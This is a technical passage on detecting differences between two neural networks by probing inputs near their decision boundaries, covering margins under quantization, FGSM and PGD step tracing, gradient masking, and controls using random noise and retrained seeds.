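In the 5-degree example, a tester needs 164 ordinary inputs or 8 boundary inputs to detect the difference with 99% confidence. When $p$ is small, the number needed is roughly $4.6/p$, so halving $p$ doubles the number of inputs. Le Merrer and Trédan found that ordinary test digits changed label less than 2% of the time under each of four alterations to their networks. At exactly 2%, a tester would need 228 ordinary digits.

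The assumption of independence matters. Suppose B's boundary is parallel to A's and lies 0.02 above it. Every input 0.01 above A's boundary then gets a different label from B, and no input below A's boundary does. A tester who took all the inputs from below would see no disagreement, however many queries they made. Taking inputs from both sides of the boundary and from many places along it makes this failure less likely but not impossible, since one alteration can leave the labels of a whole group of similar inputs unchanged.

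### Evidence from quantized networks

Quantization, which stores a network's numbers at lower precision, is a good test of the argument because it usually changes the logits only a little. The 2024 paper *Accuracy is Not All You Need* found that quantized language models were more likely to change their answer when the original probabilities of the top two options were close.

Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, tested this idea by converting trained networks with four widely used tools. Before any conversion, Rane selected from 2,000 training images the 200 with the smallest margins, measured in probabilities, under the original network. One 8-bit conversion of ResNet-50, a photograph classifier, changed the labels of 51 of these images but only 10 of 200 random ones. By the formula above, detecting this difference with 99% confidence would take 16 low-margin images or 90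 random ones. The images were ordinary photographs, not FGSM inputs, so the result supports using low-margin inputs in general, not any particular way of producing them.

Kiseleva found a similar gap on CIFAR-10. Rounding a network's weights to 6 bits lowered its accuracy by 0.29 percentage points but changed its labels on 5.3% of held-out images and on 24.5% of those with low margins.

Rane also used AUROC to measure how well the margin alone predicts which labels will change. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen input whose label changed has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen input whose label did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was between 0.90 and 0.97 for ResNet-50. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) applied several kinds of compression to a model that chooses among options and reported a wider range, from 0.72 to 0.99.

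The change often had little effect on the test accuracy of these networks. Another 8-bit version of ResNet-50 labeled 4.07% of 7,854 evaluation images differently from the original, but its accuracy was only 0.15 percentage points lower. It corrected 102 of the original's mistakes, made 114 new ones, and replaced one wrong label with another in about a hundred other cases.

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, give a formula for the chance that a decision changes. They studied reward models, which score the responses of a language model, and defined the margin $m$ as the difference between the scores of two responses. If quantization adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to this difference, the preference reverses with probability

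$$P(\text{change}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right).$$

The 5-degree example follows the same formula, with the distance $h$ as the margin and $\tan 5^\circ$ as $\sigma$. The chance of a reversal is 50% at a margin of zero, 16% at $\sigma$ and 2.3% at $2\sigma$. As expected, between 88.9% and 100% of the reversals occurred at margins below $2\sigma$ across 30 combinations of reward model and quantization method. The formula predicted too many reversals in all 30 cases, so the noise is not exactly Gaussian and independent of the margin.

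It was less accurate for language models that judge which of two responses is better. In one case it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would change, but 37.6% did, because many reversals occurred at margins of three to five times $\sigma$. A tester who used only inputs with the smallest margins would still have found disagreements, but missed much of how the two versions differed.

### Narrow margins in a quantum classifier

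The margin also matters when the network stays fixed and the input moves. In *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection*, Ajmal, Halunen and colleagues (2026) trained two small quantum classifiers to recognise denial-of-service attacks in network traffic. Each classifier has four inputs and one output between −1 and 1. The output's sign gives the label, and its distance from zero is the margin. On attacks that the models classified correctly, the median margin was 0.54 for one model and 0.07 for the other. Their accuracies were much closer, at 92.2% and 86.8%.

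At an epsilon of 0.05, or 1.6% of the input range, FGSM changed the label of 48.9% of the attacks that the narrow-margin model had detected. Random noise with the same limit changed 2.0%. Neither changed any of the wide-margin model's labels at this epsilon. FGSM succeeded against the wide-margin model on 5.0% of inputs at an epsilon of 0.2 and on 71.7% at 0.5.

These percentages come from just 60 attack samples. The narrow-margin model had already misclassified 15 of them, so 48.9% means 22 out of 45. The team also trained the models with different optimisation algorithms, so the models differed in more than their margins. In 18 further measurements from runs with a single optimiser, median margins ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 and had no consistent link with vulnerability. Ajmal and colleagues therefore describe the margin as associated with vulnerability, not as a proven cause of it. Their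 experiment fits the margin argument but is weaker evidence for it than the quantization studies, which compare each network with an altered version of itself.

### Compressing the image instead of the network

In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) measured how compressing images, mainly as JPEG files, affects the region around an input where the label stays the same. They did not change the networks, so their results are not direct evidence about quantized weights.

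For each of 100 correctly classified images, Evans and colleagues sampled a grid of 61 by 61 points on a plane through the image. One axis of the plane was the gradient of the loss, and the other was a random direction at right angles to it. They classified every point with and without JPEG compression. As they lowered the JPEG quality from 95 to 10, the share of points that kept the correct label and the average margin both fell. Stronger compression thus brought the boundary closer to the images, at least within these planes.

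How much this helps an attacker is less clear. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, one network's accuracy was about 8.5% when FGSM followed JPEG compression. The paper's text gives 23.4% for FGSM alone, but a table gives 10.03% for the same setting, so adding compression could have lowered accuracy by about 15 points or by less than 2. The paper also presents a formula as an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, but the proof establishes only a lower limit, because it bounds how fast the logits can change.

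The study is still relevant to comparing networks because, to someone who submits images and receives labels, a network with a JPEG compression step in front of it is a different classifier from the same network without one. An operator who adds such a step to save bandwidth can change the labels of inputs near the boundary without changing the network's weights.

### Large changes and harmless changes

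The margin argument applies only to small changes in the logits. If the change at some input is large, the label can differ there even when A's margin is wide, as with the stamped faces of the trojaned network. In some of Rane's experiments, this happens at nearly every input. One 8-bit conversion of EfficientNet, another photograph classifier, changed 98% of its labels. Across that network's conversions, the margin predicted poorly which inputs were affected, with an AUROC as low as 0.63. Rane had publicly claimed in advance that the margin would predict changes well for every 8-bit conversion, and reports that this claim failed. Ordinary inputs are enough to detect damage on this scale, but tests on ordinary and boundary inputs may both miss a large change confined to a few unusual inputs.

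Boundary inputs are also sensitive to unimportant changes. In *iNNformant*, Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021) ran identical networks with identical software on different processors, whose arithmetic differs slightly in the last digits. They used a version of FGSM that takes many progressively smaller steps to move images so close to the boundary that these differences decided the label. One clothing image was labeled "Shirt" with 50.00011% confidence on one processor and "Coat" with 49.99996% on another. The search produced an input that singled out one of four processor families for 70.5% of the starting clothing images and 28.25% of the starting CIFAR-10 photographs.

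Schlögl and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because they were trying to identify the hardware. In a test of whether a model has changed, it would cause false alarms. Le Merrer and Trédan argue that false alarms cannot occur if the original model is deterministic, since its owner has recorded the correct answers in advance. But in Schlögl and colleagues' experiment, results differed between processors even though each processor was perfectly consistent, so the recorded answers are reliable only if the hardware stays the same.

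A tester can avoid some false alarms by using inputs a little further from the boundary. In the plane, if harmless changes rotate the boundary by no more than 0.01 degrees, they will almost never change the classification of inputs at a distance of 0.01, but a 5-degree rotation will still change it 45% of the time. This works only if the harmless changes are much smaller than the ones the tester wants to find, which was not the case in Rane's experiments. An 8-bit conversion needs a sample of images to choose its rounding scales. Two conversions of ResNet-50 that differed only in this sample disagreed on 3.44% of the evaluation images, nearly as many as the 4.07% on which one of them disagreed with the original.

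## How close to the boundary does one gradient-sign step land?

FGSM moves every image by the same amount, regardless of its distance from the decision boundary. An image that starts close to the boundary can end up well past it, and one that starts far away may not reach it. Small differences between two networks change labels only near the boundary, so if a tester uses one epsilon for every image, many of the images will land too far from the boundary to reveal a difference.

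### A fixed step from different starting points

For the earlier linear classifier with 100 weights of 0.1 or −0.1, FGSM with an epsilon of 0.1 lowers every positive score by 1.0, so only inputs with scores near 1 land near zero. An input with a score of 0.1 starts fairly close to the boundary but moves to −0.9, nine times as far away on the other side. An input with a score of 3 moves to 2, which is closer to the boundary, and keeps its label.

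For a linear classifier with two classes, the epsilon that takes an input exactly to the boundary is

$$\epsilon^* = \frac{m(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x m(x) \rVert_1},$$

where $m(x)$ is the margin. The L1 norm of the gradient is 10 in the example, so the input with a score of 3 needs an epsilon of 0.3. In a neural network the slopes change along the way, and the formula gives only a first estimate.

A network can have a high error rate on FGSM inputs that are far from its decision boundary. The maxout network of 2014 gave its wrong labels an average confidence of 97.6%. At that confidence, the other classes share the remaining 2.4%, so the margin is at least log(0.976/0.024), or 3.7. Such inputs show that the network is easy to fool, but a slightly altered copy would probably make the same mistakes on them.

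### Finding a crossing

To land closer to the boundary, the tester can vary the size of the step without changing its direction. They compute the gradient once, store its signs, and classify the image at a series of epsilons, such as 0, 0.01 and 0.02. The boundary lies between the first two neighbouring values that give different labels. The tester can then narrow the gap by bisection, which means classifying the image at the midpoint, keeping the half whose ends have different labels, and repeating.

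If an input to the 100-weight classifier has a score of 0.37, its label changes at a step size between 0.03 and 0.04. Halving that interval ten times narrows it to about 0.00001, which leaves the score within 0.0001 of zero. The images at the two ends of the final interval lie on opposite sides of the boundary, and the tester can use both.

Researchers who compare attacks often run FGSM as a search for the smallest epsilon that changes the label, as *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) added a similar search in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of 102 attack implementations, and counted about 40 forward and 20 backward passes through the network. A purpose-built program would need only one backward pass, because FGSM always takes its gradient at the original image.

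The series of epsilons matters because a label can change and then change back. Bisecting directly between 0 and 0.1 finds no boundary if both ends have the same label, even if the line crosses another class in between. A coarse series can also miss a narrow region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an example from a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Along one line of inputs, an exact calculation found a stretch of "strong left" that sampling had missed inside a region of "weak left".

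Sotoudeh and Thakur's exact method works for networks made of linear pieces and requires white-box access. Along a straight line, the input to each neuron in the first layer changes at a constant rate, so a program can calculate where it passes through zero and the neuron switches on or off. If the input goes from −1 at the start of the line to 3 at the end, the neuron switches a quarter of the way along. The layer is linear between switches, so the program can repeat the calculation for the next layer within each segment. In the final segments, every logit changes at a constant rate, and simple algebra gives every point where the line crosses a decision boundary. The number of segments can grow quickly with the number of layers, but Sotoudeh and Thakur report that the calculation often took seconds for networks with over 60,000 neurons.

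Bisection needs no gradient if the tester already has two images with different labels. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, repeatedly halved the line between pairs of training images from different classes. If the two images are at most a distance of 1 apart, ten halvings give a point within about 0.001 of the boundary. This works with black-box access, but the result is a blend of the two images and may not look much like either.

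### Why the crossing is only an upper bound

If an FGSM step with an epsilon of 0.05 crosses the decision boundary, the boundary is at most 0.05 away from the input in the max norm. It may be closer in another direction.

This can happen even when every logit is linear. Suppose a classifier takes a single number as input and its current logits are 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and −1 for "horse". Relative to "cat", raising the input by 1 would raise "dog" by 2 and lower "horse" by 10. The cross-entropy gradient weights these slopes by the probabilities of the two classes, which gives 0.259 × 2 − 0.035 × 10, or about 0.17. The result is positive, so FGSM raises the input, and bisecting the step size finds the dog boundary at a distance of 0.5. Finer bisection would not find the closer horse boundary, which is 0.3 away in the other direction.

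Cinà and colleagues estimated the true distances, which nobody knows for a large network, by taking the smallest successful change that any of their attacks found for each image. They gave each attack an "optimality" score, which is 100% if the attack matches the best known distance on every image and 0% if it finds no successful change within the range where the combined attacks fooled the network on every image.

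Suppose that range extends to 0.1 and the best known distances average 0.02. An attack whose distances average 0.05 would then score (0.1 − 0.05)/(0.1 − 0.02), or 62.5%. FGSM with a search over epsilon scored 62.9% on average across five CIFAR-10 networks, four of which had defences against attacks. It found no wrong label at any epsilon for 2.4% of the images. Tracing one direction therefore often gives a loose upper bound.

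A loose bound matters when the tester uses epsilon to measure distance, for example to claim that one network's boundary is closer to the data than another's. If the tester only wants boundary inputs, a point on the boundary is equally useful whether or not a closer one exists.

### Is the network linear along the step?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, dispute the 2014 claim that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. They point out that as the number of pixels grows, both the perturbation's effect on a linear score and the score itself grow. If the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, the ratio between the two stays constant.

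An experiment on MNIST 3s and 7s tested whether a linear classifier is easier to fool when the images have more pixels. The digits were enlarged from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, and the classifier's error rate was 2.7% at both sizes. Making it misclassify 99% of the digits took a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing each norm by the square root of the number of pixels gives a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes, so the classifier was no easier to fool with about fifty times as many pixels.

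Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' theorem about input size concerns untrained networks, so the result doesn't contradict it. Enlarging an image of a digit adds pixels that nearly repeat their neighbours, and a trained classifier can spread the same total weight over all of them.

Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem that has no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half. An image reaches the boundary only when its right half is turned grey, and a person would also place that image between the two classes. Linearity is therefore not sufficient to cause adversarial examples.

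Their alternative explanation is that the boundary tilts towards the data. Real images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier can tilt its boundary along a low-variance direction and barely change the labels it gives real images, but a small step in that direction then crosses the boundary. Suppose the data follow a Gaussian with a variance of 1 in one direction and 0.000001 in another. Two classifiers with boundaries tilted by 9 and 81 degrees agree on 99.8% of the data, but an input one standard deviation out along the high-variance direction is 0.99 from the first boundary and only 0.16 from the second.

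In experiments with linear classifiers, weaker regularisation led to more tilting and stronger adversarial examples. The mathematics covers only linear classifiers, so a tilted boundary is plausible in deep networks but has not yet been measured.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested deep networks by drawing a line from each test image to an FGSM version with a different label and counting the linear segments along it. If the network were exactly linear around the image, there would be one segment, but they found many. They also compared the density of segments along these lines with the density along a random direction. On one of their two image collections, the median ratio for ordinarily trained networks was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. So for about a quarter of the lines, segments were no denser in the FGSM direction than in a random one.

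A network could have many segments with nearly equal slopes, in which case the linear approximation would still be good. Sotoudeh and Thakur checked this by comparing the gradient at the original image with the gradients further along the line. The average error was more than 250%. They conclude that the basic assumption of the 2014 explanation is false.

That conclusion is right about exact linearity, but FGSM can succeed without it. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the step only needs a positive dot product with the gradient, and the gradient can change a great deal in size and direction while still meeting this condition. Their arithmetic for linear classifiers is correct, and one step does fool many networks, but linearity alone doesn't explain adversarial examples. The slope at the original image is also a poor predictor of where the label will change, so a tester should find the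 crossing by checking the network's output at points along the step instead of calculating it from the slope.

### Recomputing the gradient along the way

If the slope changes along the way, an obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and measure it again after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this. From the current image $x_i$ it computes

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{\epsilon}\left(x_i + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_i, y))\right),$$

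where $\alpha$ is the size of one small step. The projection $\mathrm{Proj}_{\epsilon}$ clips each pixel so that its total change from the original never exceeds epsilon. Many versions begin from a random point within this limit. PGD can follow a curved path that FGSM would miss, but each step costs another forward and backward pass.

PGD is designed to maximize the loss, so it can also overshoot the boundary. A tester can correct this by saving the image after each step and bisecting between the last one with the original label and the first one with a new label.

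How much the extra steps help depends on the model. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) ran both attacks on the same ResNet-50 at an epsilon of 0.1. The network classified 81.48% of the unaltered images correctly, 17.09% after FGSM, and 2.00% after ten PGD steps of 0.01. On at least 15% of the images, PGD found a wrong label within the limit and FGSM did not. On these images, FGSM may not have reached a region with a wrong label, or it may have crossed one and landed where the label was correct again. An epsilon of 0.1 is about 25 of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit image, though the paper calls such perturbations minimal. The gap between the two attacks could be different at a smaller epsilon.

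On simpler models, PGD's extra steps gain almost nothing. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) compared FGSM and PGD on logistic regression and found the same AUROC at every reported strength, from 0.904 down to 0.758. This is expected because FGSM is exact for logistic regression. For a second type of model at a strength of 0.3, the average accuracy over the classes was 62.77% under FGSM and 62.75% under PGD.

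*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compared FGSM with seven-step PGD on large pretrained image networks. As epsilon, the size of the FGSM step, grew, the FGSM perturbations differed more in direction from the PGD ones and raised the loss by less relative to them. A tester who needs only a small step to reach the boundary therefore has less reason to use PGD, which takes more computation.

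DeepFool searches for the decision boundary instead of the highest loss. As *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* describes it, each iteration treats the network as linear around the current image, calculates the distance to the boundary of every other class, and steps towards the nearest one. In the one-number example, it would compare 1/2 for "dog" with 3/10 for "horse" and correctly choose "horse". It needs the slope of each competing logit, so the amount of computation increases with the number of classes it considers.

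Cinà and colleagues tested several of these methods in the max norm on the same five CIFAR-10 networks. BIM is essentially PGD started from the original image, and APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs.

| Attack | Optimality | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a search over epsilon | 62.9% | 40 | 20 |
| DeepFool, in the Foolbox library | 46.8% | 129 | 128 |
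| BIM with a search over epsilon | 94.6% | 999 | 989 |
| APGD with a search over epsilon | 97.5% | 775 | 755 |

DeepFool's low score is surprising because the method aims at the nearest boundary. It may score low because it stops at the first crossing it reaches, while the other three methods search for the smallest epsilon that works. In the Euclidean norm, Foolbox's DeepFool scored 40.6%, slightly above the one-step gradient method's 37.9%. Results also depend heavily on the code, so a poor score may come from the software rather than the method. For example, one library's version of APGD scored only 77.5% in the max norm.

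### When the gradient is zero or misleading

More steps don't help if rounding makes the computed gradient zero. Suppose a classifier with two classes outputs a single logit $z$, which a sigmoid turns into the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the label is the positive class, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $z$ is $p - 1$. At a logit of 20, $p$ is about 0.999999998. Numbers in 32-bit arithmetic are about 0.00000006 apart just below 1, so the computer rounds $p$ to exactly 1 and the slope to exactly 0. Backpropagation multiplies the slope of $z$ with respect to each pixel by this zero, so the gradient is zero at every pixel. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged at any epsilon.

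The problem comes from subtracting two almost equal numbers. A very small gradient alone would have been harmless, because FGSM uses only the signs. Computing the probability of the other class directly gives 0.000000002, which 32-bit arithmetic can store, and this preserves the signs. The tester can also avoid the problem by taking the gradient of the logit.

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in networks with many classes. Its method rescales the logits before computing the loss, which makes the gap between the top two moderate without moving the boundary. For instance, dividing the logit of 20 by 20 gives a probability of 0.73 and a slope of −0.27. An earlier version of the method always used a gap of 1, while the 2025 version calculates the best gap for each image before each step.

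Their results include a case of gradient masking, in which a network has adversarial examples nearby but its gradients don't lead to them. A defended CIFAR-10 network classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. After 100 steps of PGD with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, at an epsilon of 8/255, its accuracy was still 79.12%, so it looked almost immune. With the rescaled loss, the same number of steps reduced its accuracy to 40.12%, which showed that the boundary was close to many more images than the first attack had suggested. Rescaling lowered accuracy by between 0.6 and 3.2 points on the other 14 defended CIFAR-10 networks they tested at this epsilon, so such an extreme case is unusual.

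FGSM uses the same cross-entropy gradient, so it has the same risk. If gradient masking in the source model keeps the test images far from that model's boundary, a second network will probably classify nearly all of them the same way. The tester could then mistake a failed search for evidence that the two networks are alike. The tester can guard against this by checking the margins of the finished images under the source model.

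Attack ensembles are meant to reduce dependence on any one method. AutoAttack, the usual standard for measuring robustness, combines white-box attacks with a black-box attack that uses no gradients, and counts an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. According to Yu and colleagues, AutoAttack takes at least 4,900 iterations. Their own 100-step attack nearly matched it on one network, reducing accuracy to 65.95% compared with AutoAttack's 65.87%, but on another network it reduced accuracy only to 47.05%, compared with 39.76%. Even an ensemble gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, since an untried attack might find a closer crossing.

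### Networks trained on FGSM inputs

Training on FGSM inputs can make FGSM unreliable for finding the boundary. In a network with label leaking, a step computed from the correct label may even move the image away from the boundary.

Catastrophic overfitting works differently, because training with a fixed epsilon measures the loss only at the end of the full step. The loss can rise and fall again before that point, leaving wrong labels in between. The collapsed network that Teymourian and colleagues examined fits this pattern, since it resisted a large step better than a small one. A tester who bisected between zero and the large step could therefore miss a boundary that testing a series of epsilons would probably reveal.

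Tracing can't correct a bad direction, such as the one FGSM gave in Pan's network after the collapse. PGD is safer for a source model with this training history.

Training against stronger attacks seems to have the opposite effect. Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear segments around images in networks trained for robustness with PGD or with DiffAI, which trains on calculated limits to a perturbation's effects. Such networks are closer to linear near the data, so a single gradient should be a better guide to their boundaries.

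### Far from the training data

How close a step lands to the boundary also depends on the starting image. Burfitt and colleagues used FGSM to estimate how much decision boundary a network has in different parts of the input space. They drew 100,000 random points from a region and measured the share whose label changed after a very small step (epsilon between 0.0003 and 0.003). A larger share indicates more boundary in that region. FGSM can miss a nearby boundary, so the measured share is in principle a lower bound.

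FGSM worked well around training images and around points between two classes, but was much less effective elsewhere. As the team trained the network past its best test performance, points far from the boundary became more likely to have extremely small gradients, many of which the computer returned as exactly zero. The team attributes this to the network becoming very confident in those regions, the same mechanism as in the sigmoid example. They recommend a different attack for points away from the training data, but do not report how often FGSM failed there.

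An older experiment had more success far from the data. Goodfellow and colleagues started from random noise and took one gradient step to raise the probability of a chosen CIFAR-10 class. The network classified the result as the chosen class 75.3% of the time on average across the ten classes, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. So the gradient doesn't always vanish far from the data, and the outcome probably depends on how the network was trained and for how long. A tester who starts from ordinary images avoids most of this uncertainty and can discard any image whose gradient is zero.

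## How is the test run on two networks, and how is the result read?

The test computes FGSM steps on one network, A, and checks how the other network, B, labels the images near A's boundary. The procedure below combines parts from several papers, none of which tests the whole combination. The closest, *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022), takes images that both networks label correctly, makes adversarial examples on each network and counts how many fool the other. It uses PGD at a single epsilon, so it doesn't locate the point where the label changes. *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking* (Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan, 2017) uses FGSM and keeps both the images that have crossed the boundary ("true adversaries") and those that have moved towards it but kept the correct label ("false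 adversaries").

### The procedure

1. Collect ordinary images that A and B both label correctly.
2. For each image, compute the gradient of the loss on A and keep its signs.
3. Test A at a series of epsilons and bisect to find where its label first changes.
4. Keep one image from just before A's crossing and one from just after it.
5. Submit both images to B. If queries are cheap, submit the whole series as well.
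6. Repeat with B as the source model.
7. Report the disagreement rate separately for each epsilon and each source model.

Because of step 1, any later disagreement must come from the perturbation. The selection also removes every image on which the networks already disagreed, so the tester should report the disagreement rate on the full test set too. Without labelled data, the tester can instead select images on which A and B agree. Some images keep the same label at every epsilon tried. The tester should count these as well, since dropping them leaves only images that were unusually close to the boundary.

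The precision of the image file limits how closely an image can approach the crossing. If B is an online service that accepts 8-bit images, saving a perturbed image rounds each pixel to a multiple of 1/255 (about 0.004). The original pixels are already multiples of 1/255, so the perturbed image is saved unchanged only if epsilon is also a multiple of 1/255. Bisecting to 0.00001 would therefore be wasted effort, and the tester should check A's label on the saved file.

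Step 6 requires white-box access to B, but it is worth doing where possible because transfer is not symmetric. Examples made on one network may fool a second more often than examples made on the second fool the first. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) found this especially for networks with different architectures. A one-way test is still informative. Hwang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the one-way and two-way versions of their score.

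The disagreement rate also requires A and B to use the same classes, because it compares their labels directly. *ModelDiff* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) avoids this requirement by pairing each ordinary image with an adversarial version and measuring how far each network's output moves between the two. This gives each network a list of distances, one per pair, and the lists can be compared even when the networks use different classes.

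### An example with two scores

Suppose classifiers A and B each take two numbers and output "positive" if their score is above zero. A's score is $x_1 + 0.5x_2$ and B's is $0.8x_1 + 0.7x_2$. At the input (0.4, 0.2), A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.46, so both output "positive". Both of A's weights are positive, so FGSM lowers both numbers by epsilon. Each classifier's weights add up to 1.5, so each score falls by 1.5 times epsilon. B's label changes when epsilon reaches 0.46/1.5, about 0.307, and A's changes at 0.5/1.5, about 0.333.

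| Epsilon | A's score | B's score | Same label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.46 | yes |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 | yes |
| 0.32 | 0.02 | −0.02 | no |
| 0.34 | −0.01 | −0.05 | yes |
| 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.29 | yes |

The test reveals a difference only when epsilon is between 0.307 and 0.333. A step of 0.5 fools both classifiers, so a tester who tried only that step would see no difference between them. But their boundaries meet at an angle of 14.6 degrees, so they would disagree on about 8% of ordinary inputs drawn from the Gaussian distribution used earlier.

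From (0.2, 0.6), B changes label after A instead of before it. A again scores 0.5 and changes label at 0.333, but B scores 0.58 and changes at 0.387. Both classifiers give the same label to an image from just before A's crossing, but different labels to one from just after it. Step 4 keeps both images because the earlier one reveals the difference when B changes first, and the later one reveals it when B changes second.

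If each classifier changes label once along the line, the two disagree on exactly one image of a very close pair. The disagreement rate over all the images is then 50%, whether the classifiers differ slightly or greatly. The size of the difference is the gap between their crossings, which is 0.027 on the line from the first input and 0.053 on the line from the second. To measure this gap, the tester also has to find B's crossing.

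An option that takes less computation is to choose a tolerance $\delta$ and keep the images at $\delta$ before and $\delta$ after A's crossing. A pair then contains a disagreement only if the two crossings are more than $\delta$ apart. With a tolerance of 0.03, the first input produces no disagreement and the second produces one. The share of pairs with a disagreement therefore depends on the tolerance, and the tester should report both.

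Submitting the whole series to B also guards against errors from repeated boundary crossings. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) examined straight lines between pairs of images and found that most crossed the boundary once. Some crossed it several times, which was more common for lines between test images than for lines between training images.

In the example, exchanging A and B makes no difference because B's weights are also positive, so both classifiers have the same FGSM direction. If the signs of B's weights didn't match those of A's, the two directions would differ, and each could reveal differences between the classifiers that the other would not.

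### The four outcomes

At any one epsilon, an image's label can change under neither network, only A, only B, or both. The following invented counts are for 500 photographs that both networks initially labelled correctly.

| Outcome | Photographs | Disagreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither label changes | 100 | no |
| Only A's label changes | 120 | yes |
| Only B's label changes | 30 | yes |
| Both change, to the same label | 230 | no |
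| Both change, to different labels | 20 | yes |

The disagreement rate is 170/500, or 34%.

When neither label changes, the step was probably too short, or A's gradient was zero or misleading, so the photograph is poor evidence that the networks are alike.

If only A's prediction changes, B's boundary usually lies further along the line. The step is designed to raise A's loss, so some inputs will give this result even when the networks are very similar. If many inputs still give it at epsilons well past the point where A's prediction changes, this suggests that the boundaries are far apart in this direction, or that B resists perturbations better in general.

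If only B's label changes, B's boundary is closer than A's even in the direction computed to mislead A. B may have started with a smaller margin, as it did at (0.4, 0.2), or it may be more sensitive to perturbations of every kind. The noise control below helps distinguish these explanations.

When both labels change, epsilon is probably too large to separate the networks, and the tester should try smaller steps. The networks may still disagree, for example if A's label changes from "cat" to "dog" and B's changes from "cat" to "frog". Hwang and colleagues' score counts this as a successful attack, just as it counts a shared mistake, so the score is not interchangeable with the disagreement rate.

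### Controls for noise and for random seeds

A disagreement rate of 34% is hard to interpret without a baseline. The first control replaces the gradient signs with random ones, so every pixel still moves by epsilon, and clips the result in the same way. If A and B disagree about as often on these images as on the FGSM images, the FGSM direction did not add to the disagreement, and the test may only show that one network handles noise badly.

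Random signs rarely bring an image near the boundary, so this control changes both the direction of the step and the distance from the boundary. To separate the two effects, the tester can follow each random direction until A's label changes and query B there. The step will usually have to be much larger than for FGSM, and the image may become very noisy. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) used such a search for another purpose in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, measuring the distance to the boundary in 10 random directions for each of 5,000 images.

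The second control is a network with A's architecture and training data but a different random seed. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) lists the initial weights, the order of the training examples, the sampling of the data and parallel computation on graphics processors as major sources of randomness in training. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) measures the resulting variation as the probability that two training runs give a randomly drawn input different labels. The seed control measures the same probability on boundary inputs. If B disagrees with A about as often as the retrained network does, the test gives no reason to think that B differs from A by more than randomness in training would produce.

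Somepalli and colleagues show how much chance can affect a network's labels away from the test images. They drew three training images at a time from CIFAR-10, laid a plane through them and had two networks classify 2,500 points on it. Their reproducibility score is the share of points that both networks label the same, averaged over 500 planes. They trained each architecture five times and compared the runs.

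| Architecture, trained with stochastic gradient descent | Test accuracy | Reproducibility between runs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.30% | 83.74% |
| VGG | 93.13% | 80.92% |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.04% | 66.51% |
| Vision transformer | 75.49% | 75.13% |

Two ResNet-18s that each misclassify 4.70% of the test images can disagree on at most 9.4% of them, but the runs disagreed on 16.26% of the points in the planes. The score also depended on the training algorithm and the width of the network, so a tester can't use a baseline from another architecture. These figures can't serve as a baseline for FGSM either, because most of the points are blends of three photographs and weren't chosen to be near the boundary.

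Hwang and colleagues criticise the score because it varies a lot with the choice of planes when there are many classes. For two ImageNet networks, the score's standard deviation across repeated samples was 4.49 percentage points with 10 planes, compared with 1.88 for their own measure using the same amount of computation. With 100 planes, the score's standard deviation fell to 1.54. Somepalli and colleagues used 500 planes, and CIFAR-10 has only 120 combinations of three classes, so the criticism applies less to their experiment.

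Hwang and colleagues' experiment with retrained networks gives a closer baseline. Their score is the natural logarithm of the percentage of adversarial examples that fool the other network, so complete transfer scores about 4.6. ResNet-50s that differed only in their random seed had an average score of 4.23, which corresponds to about 69%, so about three in ten examples made on one failed to fool the other. The average over 69 different architectures was 2.73, or about 15%. The experiment used 50-step PGD examples at an epsilon of 8/255, and the rate for FGSM could differ.

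In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how far the boundary is from CIFAR-10 images and how sharply it curves. The results were consistent across random seeds, and the training method affected them much more than the architecture did. The seed control is still necessary, because two boundaries can be equally far from an image and equally curved but in different places.

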